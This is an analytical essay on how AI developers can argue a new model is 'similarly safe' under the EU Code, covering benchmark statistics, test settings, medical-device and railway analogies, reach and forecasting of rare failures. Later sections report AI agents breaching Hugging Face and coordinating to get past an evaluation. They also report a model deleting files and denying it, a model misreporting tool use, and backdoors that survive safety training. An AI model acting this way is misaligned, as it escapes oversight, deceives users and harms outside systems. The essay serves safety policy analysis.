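Medical researchers deal with this problem by reversing the burden of proof. To show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one, they decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then test whether they can rule it out. A developer could do the same. If it decides that a gain of 5 points would matter, it needs about 1,200 questions per model to have an 80% chance of ruling out such a gain when the two models are equal. To rule out a gain of 2 points, it needs about 7,400. The Code calls for "light-weight" benchmarks here, and a benchmark of that size meets that description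 only if a computer can grade the answers.

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because neither can get an easier set. Suppose Birch Lite answers 18 questions that Birch missed and misses 10 that Birch answered. The difference is still 4 points, but the standard error falls to about 2.6 points and the interval narrows to between −1 and 9 points. This estimate is clearly better, but it doesn't rule out a gain of 5 points.

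A company might read "within a negligible margin of error" to mean that any difference smaller than the margin of error counts as equality, in which case Birch Lite passes. The phrase could also mean that the margin itself must be negligible, and nearly 10 points either way is not. The second reading fits better with the duty to leave a safety margin for measurement error, since a company that allows for error in the dangerous direction has to consider the 13 points.

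The rule needs some tolerance. If two equally capable models are tested on ten independent benchmarks, chance alone will give the new model the higher score on about five. The chance that it scores higher on none is only about one in a thousand, so without any tolerance, almost no model could qualify as equal to another. The company should set the tolerance before it sees the scores.

### Matching the settings

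Asking thousands of questions doesn't make a comparison reliable if the company tests the two models under different conditions. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of results for the same model. In the Standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter set-up preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work.

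| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 99.9% in the Provider Adapter and 62.7% in the Standard set-up, a gap of 37 points. Spending does not explain the gap, because the higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the lower-scoring one about $26,000. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard set-up at maximum effort. No simple conversion between the two kinds of score exists either, because Astra did worse at low effort than at none in the Standard set-up, while the effort setting hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter.

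Astra scores 37 points lower in the Standard set-up than in the Provider Adapter. If a company tested the reference model in the Provider Adapter and the new model in the Standard set-up, it might therefore judge the new model similarly safe even if it was considerably more capable.

People have already compared scores from different set-ups by accident, which exaggerated progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely spread comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard set-up, and TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard set-up. That is still a very large lead of 55 points, but the other 37 points of the 92-point gap came from changing the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3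 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect in July. With the two settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the Standard set-up compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its own developer built for it. A safety comparison needs a test with identical settings to show that any difference comes from the models. It also needs to test each model with the settings that make it most capable, because a determined attacker will use them, and settings that suit Birch may not suit Birch Lite.

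Underestimating the new model's capabilities is worse than underestimating the reference model's. If the developer underestimates the reference model, the new model looks relatively more dangerous, and the worst result is some unnecessary work. If the developer underestimates the new model, a dangerous model can pass the assessment. A developer with limited time should therefore spend more of it on elicitation for the new model.

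### What equal scores leave out

ARC-AGI-3 measures skill at unfamiliar games, which is only loosely related to danger. But even when two models score equally on a well-chosen hacking test, with matched settings and plenty of questions, one can still be more dangerous than the other.

Two systems with the same overall score may have different skills. If Birch and Birch Lite each answer 120 of the same 200 questions correctly, they may have as few as 40 correct answers in common. Birch Lite could be worse than Birch at breaking into networks but better at hiding once inside, which would make it more useful to some gangs. Separate benchmarks for each stage of an attack would reveal the difference, as long as the company doesn't average the scores.

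Two systems may also both score at the top of the scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark. Later models can at best equal that score, so ExploitBench cannot show that a successor is more capable than Astra, however large the improvement.

Equally capable models can also differ in their propensities. Two models may both get 60% on the hacking questions, while one takes an unauthorised step in one task out of a thousand and the other in one out of ten thousand. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its propensities.

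A system's capability also depends on its tools. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, which seems right. If Birch can only give advice while Birch Lite can also run code, they are not necessarily equally useful to a criminal, even if they know the same facts about hacking.

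Safeguards can make just as large a difference. If Birch's filters stop 90% of harmful requests and Birch Lite's stop 50%, Birch Lite helps with five times as many, even though testers who switch the filters off will find the models equally capable.

The Code addresses all these cases through its condition on differences between the models, which covers propensities, tools and safeguards as well as capabilities. However, the condition mentions only "known" differences, and a company that has never compared two models' honesty knows of no difference in their honesty. The duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations of the new model partly addresses this weakness, because those evaluations must cover whatever capabilities and propensities bear on the risk. But a company can still overlook a difference in good faith, and under this rule there are no outside evaluators to point it out.

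### Models that predate the Code

A model released since July 2025 can be a reference only if an assessment found its risk acceptable. An older model qualifies without an assessment if it was already on the market, the company knows enough about it, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. The candidates include some powerful models. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter gives OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time.

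The exception weakens the rule, because a model that has been on sale is not necessarily safe. But there was probably no good alternative at first. When the Commission published the Code, no model had completed the Code's assessment, so without the exception there would have been nothing to compare a new model with.

The exception also matters less as time passes. By November 2026, every model that predates the Code is at least sixteen months old, too old to count as frontier under Brundage and colleagues' one-year rule. A new frontier model is likely to outscore all of them on at least one relevant benchmark and so fail the benchmark condition. The exception is now most useful to developers of smaller or cheaper models that still fall under the Act.

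Whether the exception covers those models depends on what counts as reasonable grounds to think an old model's risk unacceptable. If o3's developer learned in 2026 that new software made o3 much better at planning attacks, that would surely count. The absence of any proper assessment is a less clear case, but it probably would not count, because the exception would then be nearly pointless.

### Chains of medical devices

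The United States has had a similar rule for medical devices since 1976. A company can sell many kinds of device without directly proving that they are safe if it shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The Institute of Medicine's review of the system, *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011), explains the test that Congress wrote into law in 1990. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the company must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions.

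This resembles the Code's conditions, including the search for new kinds of danger. But the FDA accepted predicates that had reached the market by the same route, and the 1990 law confirmed the practice. Each device could be cleared by comparison with an earlier one, in a chain going back to devices on sale in 1976, most of which nobody had tested by modern standards. The committee objected that the FDA was comparing new devices with "some other device whose safety and effectiveness may never have been assessed". The agency's records were so poor that it could not trace the chains. A company did not have to choose the best predicate, or even one still on sale. The FDA estimated that 29% of the devices it had cleared had never reached the market or were no longer available, and all of them could still be predicates.

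*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Surgeons implant these meshes to support weak tissue. The typical mesh had 33 ancestors over seven generations, and 97% of the devices in the family tree descended from six meshes sold before 1976. Of the 74 meshes with a traceable ancestry, 12 descended from devices that had since been recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. The recalled ancestor was, on average, three generations back.

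A new mesh descended from a recalled one does not necessarily have the same flaw. An expert quoted by RAPS (2023), a professional society for people who work in regulation, points out that a recall may result from a change the manufacturer made after a device was cleared, or from circumstances nobody foresaw. Still, a doctor would have had little evidence for judging whether a particular mesh had inherited a flaw. Zargar and Carr looked up the 11 meshes with more than a hundred descendants each and found no published clinical data for any of them.

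The last product in a chain of comparisons can also be very different from the first, which critics call predicate creep. *Left to Their Own Devices* gives an example. In 2008, the FDA cleared a test that identifies where in the body a cancer began, as equivalent to software that helps diagnose autoimmune diseases. It had cleared that software as equivalent to a kit that screens people for illegal drugs. All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database. Each comparison may have seemed plausible, but few people would accept a drug screen as evidence that a cancer test is safe.

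*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes how a company can also make a large change by combining predicates. One metal-on-metal hip implant had three main features, each with a separate predecessor that seemed safe. Nobody tested the combination in patients before it went on sale. The implant shed particles, and the manufacturer had to recall it.

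Something similar could happen under the Code, which lets a company use different references for different risks. Suppose a new model hacks no better than Birch and persuades people no better than a second reference, which is persuasive but poor at hacking. The new model could talk a hospital receptionist into revealing a password and then use it to get into the network, which neither reference could do alone. The company should notice that this scenario is materially different, but only if it considers the two risks together.

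*Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, an article in the *Food and Drug Law Journal*, defends the American system against its critics as the right approach for most devices. Requiring full trials for every slightly better syringe would be expensive and would keep improvements from patients. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* suggests that the standard for equivalence may not have loosened since 2003, if the similarity of the devices' written descriptions is a fair guide. That is reassuring about each change, but a long chain of equally small changes can still add up to a large one. The FDA tried to improve the choice of predicates in 2023 by issuing draft guidance that recommended those without design-related recalls, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices*.

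### Could the same thing happen under the Code?

Suppose each new model may score up to 2 points higher than its reference on the hacking benchmark, and then becomes the reference for the next model. If the first reference scores 60%, the tenth release after it could score 80%. On a test of 200 questions, a 2-point increase would not be detectable, so the developer could sincerely describe each release as about as safe as the last, even though the total increase of 20 points is more than four standard errors.

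Appendix 2.1 probably prevents this. A model released since July 2025 can be a reference only after it has gone through the full assessment. When a reference loses its status, the Code requires the company to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment for any model that relied on it. This implies that such a model had not completed the full assessment. On this reading, Birch Lite cannot be a reference until its developer does the work it skipped, including an outside evaluation, so every chain ends after one step.

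However, the text does not say so outright, and a company could make a decent case for the opposite view. A developer that searches properly and finds no qualified outside evaluator has presumably still completed the full assessment, and the company might argue that a similarly safe model should be treated the same way. The AI Office could settle the question with a sentence of guidance, preferably before somebody builds a chain.

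Even if the company were right, the drift would have a limit that medical devices lack, because every release must also meet the company's own criteria for acceptable risk, which do not change with the reference. If those criteria require stricter safeguards above 70%, the sixth release in the example, at 72%, needs them however closely it resembles the fifth. But an earlier release, such as the fifth at 70%, could go on sale without an outside evaluation even though it scores 10 points higher than the last model outsiders tested.

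### How railways use a reference

European railways have a rule for handling a series of small changes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) tells railway companies how to assess changes that might affect safety. If a change is not significant, the company only has to record why. But when it decides whether a change is significant, it must take into account all recent safety-related changes that it judged not significant. Ten small alterations to a signalling system can therefore trigger the full procedure together. A matching rule for AI would compare every release with the last model that had a full assessment. In the example above, the third release would then be 6 points above its reference instead of 2.

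When a railway company makes a significant change, it can show that a hazard is under control by following recognised rules of practice, by estimating the risk explicitly, or by comparing the new system with a "reference system". The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions and connections to other equipment, and work under similar operating and environmental conditions. A level crossing on a quiet branch line would be a poor reference for one on a busy main line, even if the barriers were identical.

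Where the new system differs from the reference, the company has to show that the new system is at least as safe, or add protective measures. To show this, it can use another reference or either of the other two methods. An independent assessor then checks the work. The assessor may come from inside the company, but has to meet set standards of competence and impartiality.

The Code is more lenient than the railway rule in two ways. It accepts models that predate it, whether or not they would pass an assessment today, and it waives outside evaluation when a company claims that its new model is similar to an old one. The railway rule still requires an independent check in that case, which seems wiser, since deciding whether two systems are alike takes judgement and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. The check could be much smaller than a full evaluation. An outsider might need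 only a few days to confirm that the settings matched, that the test was large enough and that nobody had overlooked a difference in the safeguards.

There are also reasons to be stricter with AI than with railways. Engineers can list the few functions of a railway signal, but no such list exists for a general-purpose model, so nobody can be sure of having compared two models in every respect that matters. Some users also look for ways to misuse a model, whereas people rarely try to misuse a level crossing.

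### Security for models weaker than a free one

The Code normally requires companies to protect their models from theft and unauthorised access, for example by encrypting the parameters and checking the backgrounds of staff who can access them. It exempts a model from these duties if the model is less capable than at least one other model whose parameters anyone can download, even if that other model is not safe.

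Samwald and colleagues give no reason for the exemption, but presumably a gang that can download a better model than Birch gains nothing by stealing Birch. The exemption applies even if the free model's risk is unacceptable, because the comparison is with what criminals can already do, and guarding Birch more closely would not undo the free model's release. Birch's developer is exempt only from the security duties, and still has to assess Birch and keep its other risks acceptable.

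The argument works best when the free model is better at everything. The Code does not specify whether "inferior" means worse overall or worse in every respect that matters. A free model might write better software than Birch but be much worse at virology, perhaps because its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. A terrorist would then have a good reason to steal Birch. To fit its rationale, the exemption should apply only if the free model is at least as good as Birch at every dangerous task.

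The exemption also covers security duties in the Code that have little to do with theft, such as checking training data for signs of tampering. If a saboteur trains Birch to insert hidden flaws into the software it writes, its customers will suffer even if a better model is available on the internet. A narrower exemption could lift the duties that guard against copying and keep the ones that guard against sabotage.

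## How reach changes what must be shown

Even if Alder and Birch were equally capable, a flaw would have far more chances to cause harm in Alder, which has a billion users, than in Birch, which has fifty thousand. If a developer wants no more than one case a year of, say, dangerously wrong advice about medicines, it therefore needs much stronger evidence of safety for Alder than for Birch.

### What the law counts

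According to *Recital 110*, an explanatory clause of the EU's AI Act, systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach". The binding definition in Article 3(65) is narrower. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale through the businesses that use the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Wide reach can therefore make a risk significant, but it does not remove the requirement for high-impact capabilities.

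Reach has a larger role in Recital 111 of the Act, which says a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the market. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, quotes the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It must also consider the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold. Birch would meet the presumption if a fifth of its users were European businesses, but the Commission would also consider other criteria before designating it.

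The Commission could designate a mediocre but very popular model as having systemic risk because of its market impact. Yet on a strict reading of the definition, few of that model's risks would be systemic, since few would be specific to high-impact capabilities. Its developer would then have the same duties as a frontier company but few risks to apply them to.

The Code also gives more weight to capability than to reach. Samwald and colleagues list specificity to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of systemic risk, but being "reach-dependent" (growing with the model's reach) as only a contributing one. They list the number of users as a possible source of risk, including people who use the model through another company's product. But the companies' risk tiers must refer to capabilities and need not mention users. Alder and Birch could therefore fall into the same tier,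 and their difference in reach would appear only in the estimate of probability and severity.

The Code does require companies to keep track of reach. They must explain their assumptions about how people will use the model, and update their report to the AI Office if a material change in use undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. If Birch gained fifty million users, its developer might have to reopen the assessment even if it had not changed the model.

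### Four kinds of reach

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They leave out people who only read an AI-written article or receive an automated decision, because otherwise nearly every internet user would count. This definition is sensible for a legal threshold, but to estimate harm, a company needs to know how many people use the model, how much they use it, what other firms have built on it, and how many copies are beyond its control.

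The number of users matters most when harm depends on who is using the model. If one person in 100,000 would take a chatbot's flattery as a reason to stop their medication, a billion users would include 10,000 such people. When every use carries a similar risk, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, the number of uses matters most. User counts can understate this number, because one engineer running a thousand agents overnight may account for more use than a small town.

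A developer can't directly count the people who use its model through other firms' products. A firm that sells appointment software to hospitals might have a single account with Alder's developer and four million patients using its software. Röttger and colleagues warn that counting accounts can substantially underestimate reach, and they propose that the firm also report its own user numbers. Products also make failures more likely to happen together. If an update makes Alder worse at handling dates, every hospital with that software may start booking wrong appointments on the same day.

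A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. Suppose a model causes one harm per million uses, and the developer's own service handles ten million uses a day. If the developer discovers the fault and withdraws the model after two weeks, the service will have caused about 140 harms. Downloaded copies used only a million times a day would cause about 1,800 if people kept using them for five years.

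The Code lists withdrawal and recall as possible responses to an unacceptable risk, but neither works on a downloaded copy. The Code also suggests keeping the parameters private at first and widening access as monitoring results come in. Once the parameters are published, the developer may not know how much people use the model. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts as a measure of reach because the counts are too loosely related to actual use, as one download may serve thousands of people or go unused.

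### What a clean trial rules out

For harms that occur at a steady rate, the basic arithmetic is:

expected harms = harms per use × number of uses

Nobody knows the rate before release, but a trial can put an upper bound on it. Suppose Alder's developer sees no harm in a trial of *N* uses. If the true rate is *p* and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. That chance is 5% when *pN* is about 3, because e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. A rate above 3/*N* would therefore have produced at least one harm in more than 95% of such trials, so 3/*N* is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

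| Clean uses in the trial | Upper bound on the rate | Harms left open in a billion uses | If the developer notices one harm in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 | 30 |

A million uses with no observed harm are still consistent with up to 3,000 harms in a billion uses. This is an upper bound, and the true number may be zero. If the developer notices only one harm in ten, the bound rises to 30,000, because the trial then shows only that the developer noticed no harms. Missed harms are a realistic worry, since someone who follows a chatbot's bad tax advice may not discover the mistake for a year and may never tell the company.

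A trial that finds one harm is only slightly weaker evidence of safety than a trial that finds none. One harm in a million uses raises the upper bound on the rate of harm from 3 to about 4.7 in a million, but it also shows that the developer can detect such harms.

Gradual release helps because the evidence grows along with the exposure. By the same arithmetic, after a million clean uses the developer could allow ten million more with an upper bound of about 30 expected harms. If those were clean too, it could allow another hundred million with about the same bound. But the developer has to notice harms quickly and be able to stop, so this approach can't be used for downloaded models or for any harm too serious to allow even once.

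### How the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that the uses are independent, that the people in the trial resemble later users, and that the model behaves the same way in both settings. Suppose a thousand volunteers supply the million uses, a thousand each. For a harm that depends on the person, such as stopping medication because the model flattered them, the sample is only a thousand people. The bound is then 3 in 1,000 people, so the trial cannot rule out harm to three million of Alder's billion users.

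The volunteers may also be unrepresentative, since a trial of new software is unlikely to attract many thirteen-year-olds or people in the middle of a breakdown. And the model that people use in December may have tools and instructions that it lacked in the June trial.

Attackers violate all of these assumptions. They learn from each refusal, so their attempts are not independent. They are also very different from typical volunteers, and they search for the rare inputs that make the model behave in ways it never did in the trial. A million ordinary conversations without a harmful answer are therefore almost no evidence of how the model will respond to an attack. If a prompt obtains a dangerous answer 1% of the time, someone who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Once someone posts the prompt on a forum, thousands of people can use it the next day.

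### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show whether a model that refused a dangerous question came close to answering it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses those near misses to predict what will happen when people ask far more questions than the testers did.

One forecasting method starts by estimating, for each test question, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. This can be done by asking the question many times or, with less computation, by calculating the probability of a particular harmful output. Most of the danger usually comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. The method converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare questions that risky are. Extending the line gives a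 forecast for rarer and riskier questions. A result from extreme value theory, the statistics of floods and other rare extremes, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

Here is an invented example, based on a test of 1,000 questions.

| How rare the question is | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
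| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

The chances in the table are 10^−4, 10^−2, 10^−1 and 10^−0.5. The exponent halves each time the question becomes ten times rarer, which appears as a straight line on the researchers' scale. A developer that asked each of the 1,000 questions once might well see no harmful answers. It would learn from the forecast that among 100,000 questions, somebody will probably find one that gets a harmful answer about a third of the time.

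Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. They had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with the results from much larger ones. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts for the riskiest question were that close. Underestimating the danger is worse than overestimating it, and the method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

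The total risk can be high even when no single question is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86%.

The method yields more information from a small test than the 3/*N* bound does, but only by assuming that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested this assumption for at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. They hope it also holds for the billions of questions a popular model receives. They drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies. The forecasts are therefore better for estimating what many unimaginative attackers will achieve than what one inventive attacker will.

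### Checking forecasts against real use

A developer can also test a new model on its customers' real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The researchers take ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counts replies that show any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool, to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers grade its real conversations the same way to check the forecast.

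This helps with two of the weaknesses of a trial, because the users are real and the conversations seldom look like tests. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from ordinary use, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2. Over a billion conversations, that would be 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000.

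Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model. They beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts are most useful in those cases, but a developer cannot tell beforehand which they will be. Much of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without these, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering may help a good deal.

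For a typical kind of misbehaviour, rates also varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. A forecast that is accurate at first may therefore be wrong by the tenth week.

Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public data. Using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. This is surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were with models several generations old, though nobody has shown that the method works for other companies' models.

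None of this helps much with very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is only about 10%, yet the failure would happen about a hundred times in a billion conversations. They suggest including more of the riskiest conversations and then correcting the estimate for the skewed sample. That would help if the developer can guess which conversations are risky, but not if the failure depends on an ability that no earlier model had, since nobody would yet have asked for it.

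### Does more reach always demand more scrutiny?

There is a good case for requiring more evidence of safety as a system reaches more users. More users mean more accidents, more people trying to get round the safeguards, and more firms connecting the model to tools its developer never considered. But for the worst harms, having few users does not by itself justify less scrutiny.

Suppose a hundred groups want to carry out a biological attack, and each would have a 1% chance of succeeding with Alder's help. If all of them can get access, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. These groups would have sought Alder out when it had a million users, so growth to a billion adds almost nothing to this risk. If the developer vets its customers so that only five of the groups get access, the chance falls to about 5%. The risk depends on whether such groups can use the model,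 and the number of users is a poor guide to that.

The Code recognises that a small number of people or events can cause disproportionate harm, which it calls "asymmetric impact". A model with 200 customers could pose this risk if one of them is a competent terrorist.

A model can also do harm before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during cybersecurity tests of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) issued a public statement on 21 July. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an internal research model, never intended for public release, drove most of the activity. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged messages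 and files on an unauthorised message board to try to get past a hacking evaluation. The agents also got into other outside systems, including one used by a Modal Labs customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The internal model had no public users, so matching scrutiny to public reach would have given it the least scrutiny. It was used heavily, with hundreds of agents working for days, but only inside the company. The Code covers this case because its definition of "use" includes a company's use of its own model.

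OpenAI needed evidence that the agents could not leave the test environment and that its staff would stop them if they tried. More testing with ordinary users would not have prevented the breach. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network but decided that the evaluation could continue. A developer has to settle such questions before it starts the tests, when the system has no users yet.

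### Which risks depend mostly on reach

Reach matters most when each harm is small or moderate and arises from ordinary use. Röttger and colleagues give political and cultural bias as examples. If a slanted answer changes the mind of one user in 500, that is a hundred people for Birch and two million for Alder. Any single conversation may look harmless, so a developer has to compare many answers to find the slant. The researchers think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but harms of this kind are almost certainly happening already, even with models well behind the frontier.

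Capability matters most when a single event would be intolerable. Suppose a developer plans to allow a billion uses and wants to show that the expected number of catastrophes among them is at most 0.01. By the 3/*N* rule, it would need 300 billion trial uses without a catastrophe, 300 times as many as it plans to allow. No trial can be that large, so the developer has to show instead that the model cannot give the help needed to cause a catastrophe, even after serious elicitation, or that safeguards and access restrictions will keep that help from anyone who would misuse it.

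| Risk | What matters most | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and misinformation | Reach | Small effects, measured across many answers and groups of users |
| Dangerous replies to vulnerable people | Reach, counted in people | A low failure rate per person, and a reliable way of noticing failures |
| Fraud and simple cyber-attacks | Both | How much the model helps each criminal, and how many criminals will use it |
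| Biological attack by a small group | Capability, and who has access | That the most skilled likely misuser cannot get decisive help |
| Loss of control inside the company | Capability and propensity | Containment and monitoring that work before anyone outside uses the model |

Fraud belongs in the middle because serious harm requires both a capable model and many criminals using it. The damage is limited if only ten fraudsters can use a model that writes perfect scam messages, or if a hundred thousand can use one that writes clumsy ones. For such risks, halving either the help each criminal gets or the number who have access roughly halves the harm, so the developer can choose whichever is easier.

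## Weighing evidence from weaker or less used systems

The day before its release, Alder had no users. Its developer could test it, but much of the other evidence was about weaker or less widely used systems: Birch's record, published studies of older models, and accidents at rival companies. This is indirect evidence, which means it is about one system, setting or population but is used to judge another. How much it should count depends on what the developer wants to infer from it.

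### Four uses of a weaker system's record

The safest use of evidence from a weaker or less used system is to show that a failure can occur. If Birch once deleted a customer's files and then denied it, Alder's developer can't dismiss that scenario as far-fetched. To infer that Alder might do the same, the developer has to assume that whatever caused the failure in Birch is still present in Alder, and sometimes it isn't. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested AI agents under pressure to hit a performance target that an unsafe shortcut would help them reach. In 16.2% of cases, the larger of two models from the Qwen3.6 family behaved safely where the smaller one failed.

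Several weaker systems may reveal a trend, which the developer can extend to Alder if it assumes the trend continues beyond the last system measured. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to be careful. Suppose a developer has to correct two faults in its models. The effort to correct flattery grows with the square root of a model's size, while the effort to correct deception starts tiny but grows with size to the power of 1.5.

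| Relative size of model | Effort on flattery | Effort on deception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 |

A developer that has built only the two smaller models sees the total grow elevenfold when size grows a hundredfold, so it would forecast about 12,000 for the largest model, a ninth of the true figure. Canale proves that if the total is a sum of fixed power laws like these, a fit to small models always underestimates the total for larger ones, because the fastest-growing fault is still hard to see in small models. In his pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct the risky dispositions that models expressed grew roughly with the square root of size overall, but faster among the larger models. The work is a preprint by one researcher, who makes no claim about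 frontier models.

A developer may also want to use Birch's record to argue that Alder will do no more harm than Birch did. This argument assumes that Alder has no dangerous ability that Birch lacked, which is hard to defend if Alder is more capable. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser. An attacker who fully exploits such a flaw can run any code on the victim's machine. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 never fully exploited a flaw, while the strongest models fully exploited 20 of the 41 on average. By the 3/*N* rule, no successes in 41 attempts would put the upper bound on Kimi K3's success rate at about 7%. The strongest models' average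 success rate was about seven times that bound, so the bound would not have held for all models.

Inferring that a weaker model lacks a capability because a stronger one does is much safer than the reverse. If the strongest available model cannot do something after serious elicitation, a model that is worse at every relevant skill probably can't either. The Code relies on a similar comparison when it exempts models from its security requirements if they are weaker than a model whose weights are freely available.

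Finally, a developer can use a weaker system to try out a method, such as a new test, a filter or a way of training out bad behaviour. Mistakes are cheaper and less dangerous with a weak model. This assumes that the method will work the same way on a stronger one. Earlier research that Canale reviews found that backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, survived safety training best in the largest models. It also found that training a model against attacks can teach it to hide its trigger. A company that tried its backdoor removal only on small models could therefore overestimate how well it works on larger ones. Tests that depend on a model not recognising them can also fail on newer models, which may be better at recognising tests.

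### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

If a weaker system has a dangerous ability, a stronger one usually has it too. Developers seldom set out to make a new model worse at chemistry or programming, because customers pay for those skills. The ability may not carry over if, for example, the developer removes dangerous material from the training data. An ability that the weaker system lacks may still appear in the stronger one, since new models are supposed to do things that old ones couldn't.

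The tests of Kimi K3 produced both kinds of evidence. The model did not fully exploit any of the 41 browser flaws, which was weak evidence about what stronger models could do. But in one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. That success was a good sign that stronger models could do it too, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

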